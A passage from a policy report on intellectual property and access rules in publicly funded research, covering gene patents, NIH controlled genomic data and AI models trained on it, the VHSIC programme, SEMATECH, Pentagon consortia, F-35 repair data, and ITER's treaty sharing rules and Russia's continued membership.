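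Williams did not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers thought its arrival had sped up the public project, and earlier access to the whole genome might outweigh slower work on 6 per cent of it. She suggested that it might have been better for a government to buy out Celera's rights with a lump-sum payment and release the genes at once, which would have rewarded the company without restricting anyone else.

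Patents on human genes, by contrast, had on average no important effect on later research or products, according to *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) by Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams. Sampat and Williams compared genes claimed in successful patent applications with genes claimed in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, which makes the outcome of an application partly a matter of luck.

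The two findings are compatible if the deciding factor is access to the data. Patent applicants have to publish the sequence they claim, so scientists can read it and start work, and many academics pay little attention to patents anyway. Celera's customers had to accept its terms before they could make full use of the sequence. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and the firms may also have found Celera's licences harder to negotiate than ordinary patent licences. Still, the comparison suggests that a public project should worry more about who holds the only copy of a result than about who holds the patent.

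In June 2013, the US Supreme Court invalidated many gene patents by ruling that nobody can patent a natural piece of DNA just by isolating it. DNA copies made in a laboratory from a gene's messenger RNA can still be patented. Myriad Genetics had held patents on *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, two genes that affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. After the ruling, other companies began selling tests for these genes, but Myriad kept its private database of patients' variants, which helped it interpret results that its competitors found puzzling.

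### Personal genomes

The reference genome came from anonymous donors. Later studies linked thousands of people's DNA to their medical records, and a genome can identify its owner even without a name, so daily release to everyone was no longer acceptable. Cook-Deegan (2017) describes how the open approach had to adapt to such constraints.

In 2007 NIH began dividing this kind of data into two tiers. Anyone can download the open tier. To use the controlled tier, a scientist and their institution must apply, explain the project, and sign an agreement not to share the data with anyone not named in the application. They may use the data only in ways the participants consented to. The scheme resembles the atomic access permit in that an outsider must state a purpose and accept security terms, but it protects research volunteers.

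Since 2025 the United States has added national security rules to these privacy rules. From 4 April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled data (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The ban depends on where the institution is, unlike the deemed export rule, which depends on a person's nationality. A separate Justice Department rule restricts transfers of bulk health and genomic data to those countries and to certain people and companies connected with them. Chinese universities can still download the first human genome, which China helped to sequence, but they cannot apply for the American data that would show what many of the differences between genomes mean.

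Universities have taken time to comply. The University of California, Los Angeles announced a review process only in October 2026, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (2026). By then, more than a dozen other universities had complied.

American scientists have noticed the computer security rules more. NIH now expects institutions that hold controlled genomic data to follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for outside bodies that handle sensitive government information. Wake Forest University had to address 110 controls, which occupied more than 25 internal teams, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) reported that scientists were looking for ways around the delays. Small universities that can't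 afford the upgrade may have to give up the data, so a rule meant to keep out foreign states could also keep out some of the researchers the data were collected for.

NIH may soon apply controlled access more widely. In December 2025 it proposed a policy (Federal Register, 2025) listing types of human data that researchers would have to place under controlled access. Researchers would also have to assess the risks of data they had already shared, but would not have to withdraw the data, which is sensible because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Comments closed in March 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version.

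### Models trained on controlled data

A generative AI model can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, so a scientist who shares a model trained on patients' genomes might also be sharing the genomes. In March 2025 NIH decided to treat such models as if they were the data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) classifies a model and its parameters (weights) as a "data derivative", the same category as other files that researchers produce from controlled data.

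An approved scientist may still train a model on controlled data if NIH has agreed to that use. They may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and must not keep it when the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project. They may not enter controlled data into a public chatbot. These duties come from the agreement the scientist signed to get the data, so they apply regardless of what the model can do or whether export law covers its weights.

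NIH described the ban on sharing and keeping models as a temporary pause and took comments on it until July 2025, but it does not seem to have published a replacement. The caution is reasonable for a model that might reveal a patient's DNA, but the rule also covers models that have been tested and found not to leak, for which it is harder to justify. The rule also makes research difficult to check, because outside scientists need approval to run the model behind a published result, and even the original team cannot run it once the project closes. The American Medical Informatics Association asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments, where outsiders could test a model without taking a copy away (comments summarised in AMIA, 2026).

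## Defence research consortia

NIH requires scientists to sign an agreement before they see unclassified genome data. The Pentagon imposed a broader restriction in the 1980s, when it put export controls on the unclassified results of a programme to make faster chips. Later in the decade it began paying half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers whose members got the results before anyone else. The Pentagon now places much of its prototype work through consortia whose members negotiate terms project by project.

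### Export controls on the VHSIC programme

In the late 1970s, the chips in new American weapons were at least ten years behind those on the commercial market. The armed forces and the space programme bought half of the semiconductors that American firms sold in 1960, but their share had fallen to a tenth by 1979, so chipmakers had little reason to design for them. In March 1980 the Defense Department began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme to close the gap. The programme cost about $918 million over ten years, according to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) ranks VHSIC as the decade's largest government-funded research effort on semiconductors.

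Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse won the main development contracts in 1981. The Pentagon preferred companies that built military electronics, because they were more likely to put the new chips into weapons, but it encouraged them to team up with commercial chipmakers.

Congress attached export controls to the programme from the start. A conference report on the 1980 defence budget called for the technology to be controlled under the ITAR, the export rules for arms, until it was no longer advanced enough to need this. The ITAR had previously covered only chips designed specifically for military use. Chips with civilian uses had come under the looser EAR, even if built to a military specification. The Program Office noted that Congress had never before chosen the export regime for a particular technology programme.

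In December 1984, the State Department published the new ITAR entry, which covered chips designed for military signal processing that exceeded 100 billion gate-hertz per square centimetre. This measure multiplies the number of logic gates on a chip by its clock speed and divides by its area. Many chips would soon exceed the threshold. The programme's second generation had to reach 10 trillion, a hundred times the threshold.

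### The universities' objection

On 12 December 1980 the programme's director, Larry Sumney, sent contractors a memorandum about unclassified work. His office wanted to review papers on chip design and manufacturing before publication, and would normally refuse permission to publish. The office did not generally control basic research, but preferred that only US citizens take part in it. At the time, about a third of first-year graduate students in physics at American universities were foreign.

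In February 1981, the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested against applying export rules to universities. Their letter is reprinted in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Under the rules, they wrote, a professor could not lecture on restricted subjects with a foreign student in the room. They added that no engineering course could separate basic research from device design, and that universities had no staff to police who visited which laboratory. They thought the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify all of it, which would be "a self-defeating effort" because many academics would change fields. They suggested that the Pentagon keep the most sensitive parts in its own classified facilities.

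Sumney answered that the publication limits did not apply to universities' VHSIC work because all of it counted as basic research. He added that academics had no trouble keeping secrets when they consulted for companies. But leaving a client's secrets out of a lecture is far easier than hiding a laboratory's research from the students who do it.

### Controlling the recipe

In February 1982 a task force led by William Perry, a future defence secretary, proposed a compromise. The Defense Science Board's *Optimal Planning and Execution of DoD VLSI Activities* (1982) recommended concentrating controls on "recipes". A recipe was the full sequence of steps and equipment settings for making a chip, together with the design software, excluding anything an expert could work out by examining the finished product. There is little point in hiding what a foreign buyer can learn by taking a chip apart.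 The recipe is more valuable because it would let the buyer make its own chips.

Officials would sort each project before signing the contract, with advice from a technical committee:

| Expected result | Control | Likely contractor |
|---|---|---|
| No recipe | None | University |
| Possibly a recipe | None during the research, but an official reviews publications | University or other research body |
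| A recipe with civilian uses | ITAR at first, then a strengthened EAR | Commercial chip, equipment or software company |
| A purely military product | Classification and ITAR, as appropriate | Defence systems company |

The scheme anticipated NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research. The scheme was weakest for research that might produce a recipe, because a university would learn only at the end whether it could publish. The task force accepted that engineers would still exchange information informally, but hoped that controls on documents, and on foreigners' access to them, would at least make people careful.

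### How firms responded

Pentagon officials disagreed for years about how tightly to control the VHSIC programme. In 1984 the policy staff wanted to classify all of it, while the research staff wanted light controls so that the technology would spread among American and allied firms. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sided with the policy staff, but industry leaders then objected and the department looked for an alternative. In March 1986 it issued an instruction that put unclassified VHSIC information under controls parallel to those for classified information. The Program Office told its managers to comply, but by its own account few contracts ever included the controls.

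Intel and AMD, both leading firms, had already decided not to take part, giving the risk of security restrictions as one reason. The contractors that joined put in about $300 million of their own money, hoping for commercial sales. They wanted to sell VHSIC technology widely and keep it from their rivals, whereas the Pentagon wanted to spread it among defence contractors and keep it out of commercial products. IBM protected itself by mixing VHSIC work with its own background IP, which the Pentagon could not force it to share.

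The Program Office gradually released parts of the programme from the ITAR. One of the first, in January 1984, was information on VHDL, a language for describing how a chip works. Engineers around the world adopted the language, and it became an industry standard. The department did not settle what counted as a VHSIC device until June 1987, more than seven years after the programme began. By 1990 the Program Office saw no reason to single out VHSIC chips, because the technology had spread through American industry and firms in Europe and the western Pacific had comparable products.

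The controls may have delayed the Soviet Union, but the Program Office's history contains no evidence either way. They more clearly hurt the programme itself, which existed to bring the best commercial chipmaking into weapons, because the threat of restrictions helped to keep out two of the best chipmakers. Intel developed a chip with more than a million transistors at its own expense. In the spring of 1988, the F-111D was the only aircraft receiving new circuit boards with VHSIC chips, although contractors blamed the limited use mainly on weapons managers who did not want to risk untried parts.

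### SEMATECH and its 14 founders

By then American chipmakers were losing the commercial market to Japan. A 1987 Defense Science Board study described this as a threat to national security and recommended a manufacturing consortium. The Reagan administration at first opposed the idea as improper industrial policy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, but Congress approved it and Reagan signed the bill.

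The founding members of SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Each paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, between $1 million and $15 million a year. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, matched their contributions up to $100 million a year. More than half of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were engineers on loan from members for six to 30 months. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and members could still do any research they liked on their own.

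Competitors who plan research together risk breaking antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced that risk. Under the Act, a court must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. If a venture that has registered with the government loses a private antitrust suit, it pays actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

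The fees were hard on small companies. A firm with sales of $20 million paid 5 per cent of that amount, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half of 1 per cent. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor also said they could not spare their best engineers for a year in Austin.

### Who got the results first

SEMATECH originally licensed its knowledge only to members for two years. After that, other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty. Equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for one year.

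Non-members and equipment makers objected to the one-year rule. A toolmaker needs to sell as many machines as it can before the next generation replaces them, so losing most of its customers for a year is expensive. SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991 and later dropped the two-year licence restriction too. Members kept the right to order new equipment first, which in practice put them six to nine months ahead. This right was much like the priority that the members of EUV LLC negotiated in 1997, except that the public paid half the cost of SEMATECH.

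Members were much less willing to share what they already knew, because they competed on their manufacturing processes. A firm with an excellent process had little to gain by teaching it to 13 rivals. Chipmakers guard even their yields, the share of chips that work, because the figure reveals how profitable a factory is.

Better equipment was a safer subject because if SEMATECH paid a toolmaker to build a more reliable etching machine, every member could buy one without revealing how it used the machine. The consortium's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, when its total budget was $233 million. Suppliers formed their own organisation, SEMI/SEMATECH, which had a seat on the consortium's board.

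LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. They complained that it had given up developing advanced manufacturing processes in order to hand out money to equipment companies. The change was probably better for the public, because the toolmakers could sell to every American chipmaker, including those that had never joined.

### Admitting foreign firms

SEMATECH admitted only American-owned companies. In 1988 it turned away NEC, which had an American factory, and Hitachi's American subsidiary. But the exclusion was never complete, because members could form joint ventures with foreign companies and equipment makers could sell abroad.

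In 1995 SEMATECH decided to work with foreign chipmakers on tools for larger, 300-millimetre silicon wafers. Toolmakers had to redesign much of their equipment for the new size, and American orders were only part of the market. A separate body, International SEMATECH, followed in 1998, and the original consortium merged its work into the new body the next year. By 2003 International SEMATECH had eight American and five foreign members.

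According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), federal funding had ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996. Members then paid more than they had while the consortium was subsidised. They evidently found it worth having, although that does not prove they would have founded it without public money. The end of federal funding also made it easier to admit foreign members, because Congress was no longer paying for research that might help them.

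### The effect on research spending

SEMATECH often gets some of the credit for the recovery of American chipmakers in the 1990s. It is hard to know how much it deserves, because in the same period the dollar fell, a trade agreement restrained Japanese competition, and demand moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American firms were stronger.

In *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow asked whether SEMATECH membership changed how much a firm spent on research. Members' spending should rise if the consortium committed them to research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to the others. But SEMATECH might instead let members share work that each would otherwise have done separately, in which case their spending should fall.

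One study used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 founders, to compare members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of other firms. The comparison allowed for each firm's past spending, its age, its lasting differences from other firms and industry-wide ups and downs. Membership reduced research spending by between 1 and 1.8 per cent of sales. Taking 1.4 per cent as typical, the study estimated that members together spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH.

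A simple version of their model shows how this could happen. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1 per cent of sales and the government matches their contributions. The pool is then worth 28 per cent of one member's sales. If each pooled dollar replaces a fraction θ of a dollar of a member's own research, the member can cut its total spending by 28θ − 1 per cent of sales and still learn as much as before. A fall of 1.4 per cent of sales implies that θ is about 0.09, so each pooled dollar had to save a member only about nine cents of its own research, because 14 firms were using it at once.

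Irwin and Klenow concluded that the evidence favoured the sharing hypothesis over the commitment hypothesis, and that sharing did not justify government funding. Firms that save money by working together should be willing to pay for it themselves.

Flamm and Wang dispute both steps. In economic theory, firms that jointly commit to a research budget may spend less than they would separately if little of each firm's research leaks to the others, so a fall in spending cannot show which motive was at work. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's argument that an inventor may earn less from an invention than society gains, even when nobody can copy it. If so, a subsidy for shared research could still be worthwhile.

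As Irwin and Klenow acknowledge, the estimate is also less reliable because firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the accounts do not show. When they asked all the current and former members, only five replied, with three reporting no effect on their research budgets and two reporting savings. The most likely reading is that duplicated research fell modestly, but the data are insufficient to establish whether the public got its money's worth, and the estimated effects on investment and productivity were too imprecise to help.

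Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and production, in return for about $17 million a year. Several executives of member firms said that SEMATECH's technology had spread most easily through personal contact and that lending engineers to Austin had been useful.

### Consortia under other transactions

The Pentagon's present consortia have little in common with SEMATECH, whose members jointly paid for research and all received the results. Members of the present consortia mostly compete with one another for separate projects, and a member that loses a competition has no claim on what the winner produces.

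The consortia's legal basis is the other transaction, a flexible agreement that avoids many standard contract terms. Congress gave DARPA the power to use such agreements for research in 1989, extended it to prototypes in 1993 and made the prototype power permanent in 2015. The private side must pay at least a third of the cost of a prototype agreement unless it involves a small business, a non-profit research institution or a "non-traditional" contractor, or a senior official approves an exception. A non-traditional contractor is a firm that has not recently done defence work under the full federal cost-accounting rules. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can order production from the same firm without holding another.

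The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *DARPA Consortia analysis and recommendations* (2017) called these agreements "very underutilized" and recommended using them in all government research programmes. Their use was already growing, with the value of the department's new prototype agreements rising from $1.4 billion in fiscal 2016 to $3.7 billion in fiscal 2018, according to GAO. Spending under other transactions reached about $16 billion in fiscal 2020, when the government used them to buy COVID-19 vaccines.

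The department often signs one umbrella agreement with a consortium manager, a company or non-profit that recruits members and handles the paperwork for a fee. Suppose a small firm has designed a chip that survives radiation. It joins the consortium, usually for modest dues, receives the manager's notices of what the department wants, and answers one with a short paper. Government experts choose the best papers and ask for full proposals. The government then picks the winner, and the manager signs a project agreement with that firm.

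Intel, which had refused to join VHSIC, took Pentagon work through this route in 2021. It agreed to provide chip manufacturing for the RAMP-C programme, with IBM, Cadence and Synopsys among its partners. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that the National Security Technology Accelerator (NSTXL) managed the underlying agreement. The Pentagon wanted access to an advanced commercial factory in the United States, and Intel wanted customers for its new business of making other companies' chips.

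### Negotiating IP and checking ownership

The umbrella agreement usually sets starting terms for IP, often close to the standard levels of data rights. The firm and the agency can change these terms for a particular project. The chip designer might keep its background IP entirely to itself, grant the agency government purpose rights in the new design, and sell it an option to buy the manufacturing data later. The Bayh-Dole Act's licence and march-in right and the usual data clauses apply only if the agreement includes them.

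The freedom to negotiate terms helps attract firms that would refuse the standard ones. It also makes the public's rights depend on how well an official negotiated, often when the agency was in a hurry. For example, when the government bought Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine through a consortium manager in 2020, the agreement let the company keep its IP. That was defensible because Pfizer had paid for the vaccine's development itself.

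Each consortium sets its own membership rules, and many exclude foreign firms or require special approval for them. A member that wants export-controlled documents may also need certification under a joint American and Canadian programme. That programme is based on a Pentagon directive from the VHSIC years, which let the department withhold unclassified technical data from the public and give them to approved contractors. For classified work, the government examines a firm's owners, lenders and directors. A company with foreign owners may still qualify if it puts American citizens in control of the sensitive business. These checks are of little use if nobody repeats them when a member later takes foreign investment.

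Outsiders have found it difficult to trace which consortium members received federal money. Spending records have often named the consortium manager as the recipient, rather than the member that did the work. The parties to the RAMP-C award did not disclose its financial terms, according to Converge Digest. GAO recommended in 2022 that the Defense Department plan its consortium awards better, and concluded in September 2025 that the department still needed better contracting data to judge whether other transactions were effective.

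### The F-35 and the missing technical data

Poorly chosen data rights can cost the government most after the research ends. The F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries, came from ordinary defence contracts rather than a consortium. When Lockheed won the development contract in 2001, the Pentagon expected the company to look after the aircraft throughout their lives, so it did not secure all the technical data that it or another company would need to take over the work.

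The US Government Accountability Office warned in 2014 that the F-35 programme had no long-term plan for intellectual property. The Defense Department did not fully know which data it owned, which it needed, and what it would cost to buy the data it lacked. By then Lockheed was already delivering aircraft, and no competitor could offer the missing data at a lower price.

In September 2023 GAO reported that only about 55 per cent of American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions, far below the services' goals. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. The military's repair depots were years behind schedule, and repairs took an average of 141 days against a target of 60. Mechanics complained that they lacked the technical data and training to diagnose faults and had to rely on contractors. In a separate report that year, GAO found that contractors had lost, damaged or destroyed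 more than a million spare parts since 2018. The Defense Department relied on the contractors' own records to track its spare parts.

GAO reported in April 2024 that the estimated cost of keeping the fleet flying over its whole life had also grown by 44 per cent in five years, from $1.1 trillion to $1.58 trillion, although the services planned to fly the aircraft less. Missing data account for only part of the increase. Inflation and a decision to keep the aircraft in service longer also raised the estimate, and shortages of spare parts would have grounded some aircraft even if every mechanic had had a complete manual.

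The government can own an aircraft and still lack what it needs to repair it. To repair a faulty radar, a depot needs drawings, test limits, diagnostic software, special tools and a source of approved parts. Some belong to Lockheed and others to its suppliers. Data rights alone do not solve the problem, because the government may have unlimited rights in a drawing but be unable to use it if the contract never required the firm to deliver it.

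Copying the part is hard because a depot can measure a metal bracket but not how the maker heat-treated it or how much wear is safe. The Defense Science Board drew the same distinction in 1982, when it wanted to keep chip recipes from the Soviet Union because they could not be read from the finished chip. With the F-35, it was the government that lacked the information it could not get from the finished part.

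The Pentagon accepted GAO's 2023 recommendations, including that it decide which maintenance to do itself and obtain the data for that work. Congress had already ordered the Air Force and Navy to take over management of F-35 maintenance from the joint programme office by October 2027. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the original arrangement "acquisition malpractice" in 2023 and promised that the government would have access to the IP it needed for the next fighter. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to seek a right to repair its equipment in new and existing contracts.

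Both houses of Congress included a broader right to repair in their drafts of the 2026 defence authorisation act, but negotiators removed it in December 2025. Defence companies had argued that forced disclosure would let competitors copy products developed at private expense and would drive commercial firms away. That objection is reasonable against a blanket rule, but less convincing against asking bidders to price the repair data before the government chooses a supplier, because a bidder that asks too much can still lose the contract.

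## ITER

The Pentagon's trouble with the F-35 came from one contract with one supplier. ITER's members have a harder problem because they have no contract with the firms that make most of the reactor's parts.

Seven members are building ITER, a fusion reactor in southern France, to find out whether fusion can work as a source of energy. The members are the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They supply most of the parts in kind, each through its own agency, which hires the contractors.

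A Japanese company that makes a magnet for ITER therefore usually works for Japan's agency. The United States also helps fund ITER, but it has no contract with that company and cannot demand its drawings. If access depended on contracts alone, the other six members would get only what the contracting member had requested. So when the members signed the ITER Agreement in 2006, they put the access rights in the treaty. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces the treaty text, including an annex on intellectual property.

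Each member must make sure that the others can obtain the rights in the annex, and must write matching terms into its contracts. This duty falls on governments, so if an agency forgets a clause, the other members have a complaint against that government but not necessarily against the firm. The treaty provides for consultation, mediation and, if both sides agree, arbitration, but not for a court to hear the complaint.

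### What the members must share

A contractor may own the rights, in every country, to what it invents for ITER. The treaty leaves each member to agree with its own firms on who holds those rights. Whoever owns the invention, the other members and the ITER Organization, which runs the project, get a free and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly sponsored fusion research. Members can pass this licence on within their own territory.

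For commercial fusion, the other members can demand a non-exclusive licence and pass it on to their own companies. The owner can charge for it, but on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. This prevents discrimination but does little to limit the price, since an owner can charge a high royalty as long as it charges everyone the same. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages owners to make deals.

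Background IP stays with its owner, but a firm that builds it into a part for ITER has to share some of it. If others need a patented technique to build, run or repair the reactor, they get a free licence to use it in public fusion research. Members can pass this licence on only to research institutes and universities.

Trade secrets and other confidential know-how have more protection than patents. The ITER Organization can use them free of charge to build, run and repair its own machine, but must keep them confidential and pay damages if it misuses them. Other members have to pay to use them. If they need them for public research, the supplier must use its "best efforts" to sell them either a licence or the finished part. For commercial fusion, a similar duty covers both patents and secrets. The distinction makes sense because a free patent licence costs the owner only royalties, whereas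 sharing a secret can destroy its value. Selling the part can let other members benefit from a secret without the supplier revealing it.

Firms in non-member countries can get licences to generated IP only under rules that the ITER Council adopts unanimously, so any member can block those rules.

Licences survive a member's withdrawal and the end of the treaty, which may come before the project is complete. The treaty runs for 35 years, until 2042, and the Council can extend it by ten years at most. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* gives 2059 as the projected completion date. Unless the members amend or replace the treaty, there will be no rules for sharing inventions from the project's last years.

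### One wall panel under the treaty

Suppose a Spanish firm makes panels for the reactor's inner wall. It already has a patent on the shape of the cooling channels and a secret method for bonding heat-resistant tiles to the metal behind them. While working on the contract, it invents a crack-detecting sensor, which the contract lets it own.

| Who wants to use it | Cooling channels (older patent) | Bonding method (trade secret) | Crack sensor (new invention) |
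|---|---|---|---|
| The ITER Organization, to repair a panel | Free | Free, in confidence | Free |
| A Korean public laboratory, for fusion research | Free | The firm must try to sell a licence or finished panels | Free |
| A Korean company designing a fusion power station | The firm must try to sell a licence or finished panels | The firm must try to sell a licence or finished panels | The firm must offer a licence, which Korea can pass on |
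| A Korean aircraft maker | The firm decides | The firm decides | The firm decides |
| An Australian fusion company | The firm decides | The firm decides | Subject to the Council's rules |

The Korean laboratory can copy the channels and the sensor, but it cannot make a good panel without the bonding method, so it will probably buy panels instead. This makes the bonding method the firm's most valuable asset, and it is also the one the firm has to share least.

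That gives the firm a reason to describe as much as possible as know-how it had before the contract. If its engineers improve the bonding method during the contract, the improvement is generated IP, and other members can use it free of charge in public research, even if the firm keeps it secret from everyone else. The annex covers only documented know-how, so the rules don't apply to a technician's feel for when a bond has set.

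### Declaring what a firm already had

To limit such disputes, ITER makes every bidder fill in a *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property*. The form has separate sections for patents, copyright, software and databases, trade marks, and know-how. For each item, the firm explains whether the work requires it and lists any licences already granted. For a trade secret, the firm must also name any outsiders it has told and say whether they signed a confidentiality agreement. A firm with nothing to declare still has to return the form. Signing the form transfers no rights, but ITER bases its access rights on what the firm discloses.

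The declarations go into a database, along with new inventions, publications and licences. Without it, the Korean laboratory might never hear of the Spanish firm's crack sensor. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes the database as the tool agencies and contractors use to make their IP available to other members. Specialists from the agencies have met every year since 2009 to discuss it.

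Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, copies the treaty's duties into its contracts. Its *Intellectual Property Provisions*, a set of model clauses for contracts in which the firm owns the results, cite the articles of the annex by number. A firm cannot claim as background IP anything it left off its declaration, and it can add an item later only if the agency agrees and the firm explains the omission. If the Spanish firm forgot to list its bonding method, it could have to share the method as if the project had paid for it.

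The clauses also stop a firm from finishing the contract and then patenting what it learned. If the firm files a patent application on the same subject within 24 months, the agency treats the content as a result of the project unless the firm can show that it did the work independently. If the supplier cannot repair a part within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price, the agency may hire someone else to do it, whatever IP the part contains, though the new repairer would still need the drawings. The US military wanted a similar right for the F-35.

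Fusion for Energy has two other models. Under joint ownership, Fusion for Energy and the contractor each hold a half share in the results. Either can use an invention for its own needs, but neither can license it without the other's written consent, and they split the income. Under the other model, Fusion for Energy owns all the results. The contractor keeps its background IP under every model.

In research contracts that precede a commercial product, Fusion for Energy may take ownership of a result if the contractor has no interest in exploiting it and four consecutive years have passed, according to the agency's *Presentation of the model F4E pre-commercial procurement contract*. This power resembles a march-in right, but its test is easier to apply than the vaguer American one, which depends on whether an owner is taking "effective steps".

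### Peaceful use and export control

Article 20 of the treaty requires members to use whatever they receive or generate through ITER solely for peaceful purposes. They may not pass it to anyone who would use it for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful purpose. Technology a member developed independently is exempt, so a country with a weapons programme does not have to give up its own work on magnets or radiation-resistant materials.

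The same article exempts members from the sharing duties when their own export laws forbid a transfer of material, equipment or technology. Korea's free licence for the crack sensor therefore lets it use the invention but does not guarantee that it will receive the drawings. Under the treaty, a member refused a transfer gets only a promise of consultation.

Fusion for Energy adds its own checks. When a contractor owns the results, it may grant only non-exclusive licences for nuclear uses. It must tell the agency before licensing a firm in the agency's member countries. If the licensee is elsewhere, the agency consults the European Commission and has 45 days to object. The contractor needs the agency's written consent to sell the invention, and the agency has three months to buy it first. The agency can also block a licence or sale that conflicts with EU countries' defence interests. Conference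 papers also require 45 days' notice.

These controls are tighter than those most American laboratories had when UniEnergy sublicensed its battery to a Chinese manufacturer. But they apply mainly to sales outside the partnership, and the partner that has worried European governments most since 2022 is Russia, a founding member.

### Russia since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western governments cut scientific ties with Russia but could not remove it from ITER. The treaty lets any member except the EU, as host, withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it has no provision for expelling a member. Ambrose (2022) reported that the White House acknowledged this in June 2022 as it began to wind down other research with Russian state institutions. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed in 2025 that the EU could not exclude Russia either,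 according to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*.

Expelling Russia would not have recovered much anyway. Russia would probably keep its licences, as it would if it withdrew, and the other members would probably keep theirs to Russian inventions. Governments that set up an international AI project on this model would have to assume that a partner keeps what it has learned, even after it leaves or is expelled.

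The June 2023 version of the EU's main sanctions regulation on Russia (EUR-Lex, 2023) bans EU funding for Russian state-controlled bodies but exempts cooperation under the ITER Agreement by name. It has no such blanket exemption for technology. European firms may not license or disclose IP or trade secrets related to listed dual-use and advanced goods to anyone in Russia, or for use there. National authorities can authorise a transfer for civil nuclear research, but must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to believe the user might be military.

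If the wall panel were on one of those lists, the Spanish firm would need its government's permission before sending drawings to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Russia's free licence under the treaty would not change that, and because of Article 20, a refusal would not break the treaty. Neither the EU nor ITER appears to have published figures on how often authorities have refused permission, so it is hard to tell how much sharing these refusals have prevented.

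Visible cooperation with Russia has continued. In July 2022 an official at Fusion for Energy expected transport sanctions to delay the project, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022). The EU's auditors gave a similar warning, but Science|Business reported that Russia was meeting its commitments and had just shipped a giant magnet from St Petersburg. In June 2026 the ITER Organization signed a new cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre. The proposed topics include plasma disruptions and training people to run reactors like ITER. Russia's science minister toured the site the following month (ITER (2026)).

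Lapenko (2026), of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, argues in *The unpeaceful atom* that ITER gives Russia superconducting, cryogenic and control technology with military uses, and that some of the Russian institutes involved also do defence work. She adds that ITER's legal immunities weaken the oversight of sanctions. The concern is plausible, since these institutes could use what they learn from ITER in their defence work, but she gives no example of a technology that went from ITER into a weapon.

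CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russian state institutions. This was easier for CERN than it would have been for ITER, because Russia was never a CERN member state. FAIR, an accelerator project in Germany, is a closer comparison. Independent lawyers found no legal grounds to exclude Rosatom, which is still a shareholder, but the project cancelled its Russian orders and is buying most of the replacements in Europe. ITER's other members could perhaps have done the same with parts Russia had not yet delivered, but it would have taken a lot of time and money. The Swedish MEP Alice Teodorescu Måwe, who wanted Russia excluded, conceded in *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025) that excluding one party could put the whole project at risk.

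Sanctions on documents also don't affect much of what Russia gained. To make its share of the magnets, Rosatom set up a plant in Glazov that can produce 30 tonnes of superconductors a year, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Like General Electric and Westinghouse in the 1950s, Rosatom learned by building things at public expense. Every ITER member gains such experience by supplying parts in kind, whatever documents it shares.

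### Opening the files to private firms

Governments designed the treaty to share technology among themselves. Private companies are now trying to build their own fusion reactors, but the annex gives them no direct rights. A start-up that wants a licence to the crack sensor must get it through its own government or negotiate with the Spanish firm.

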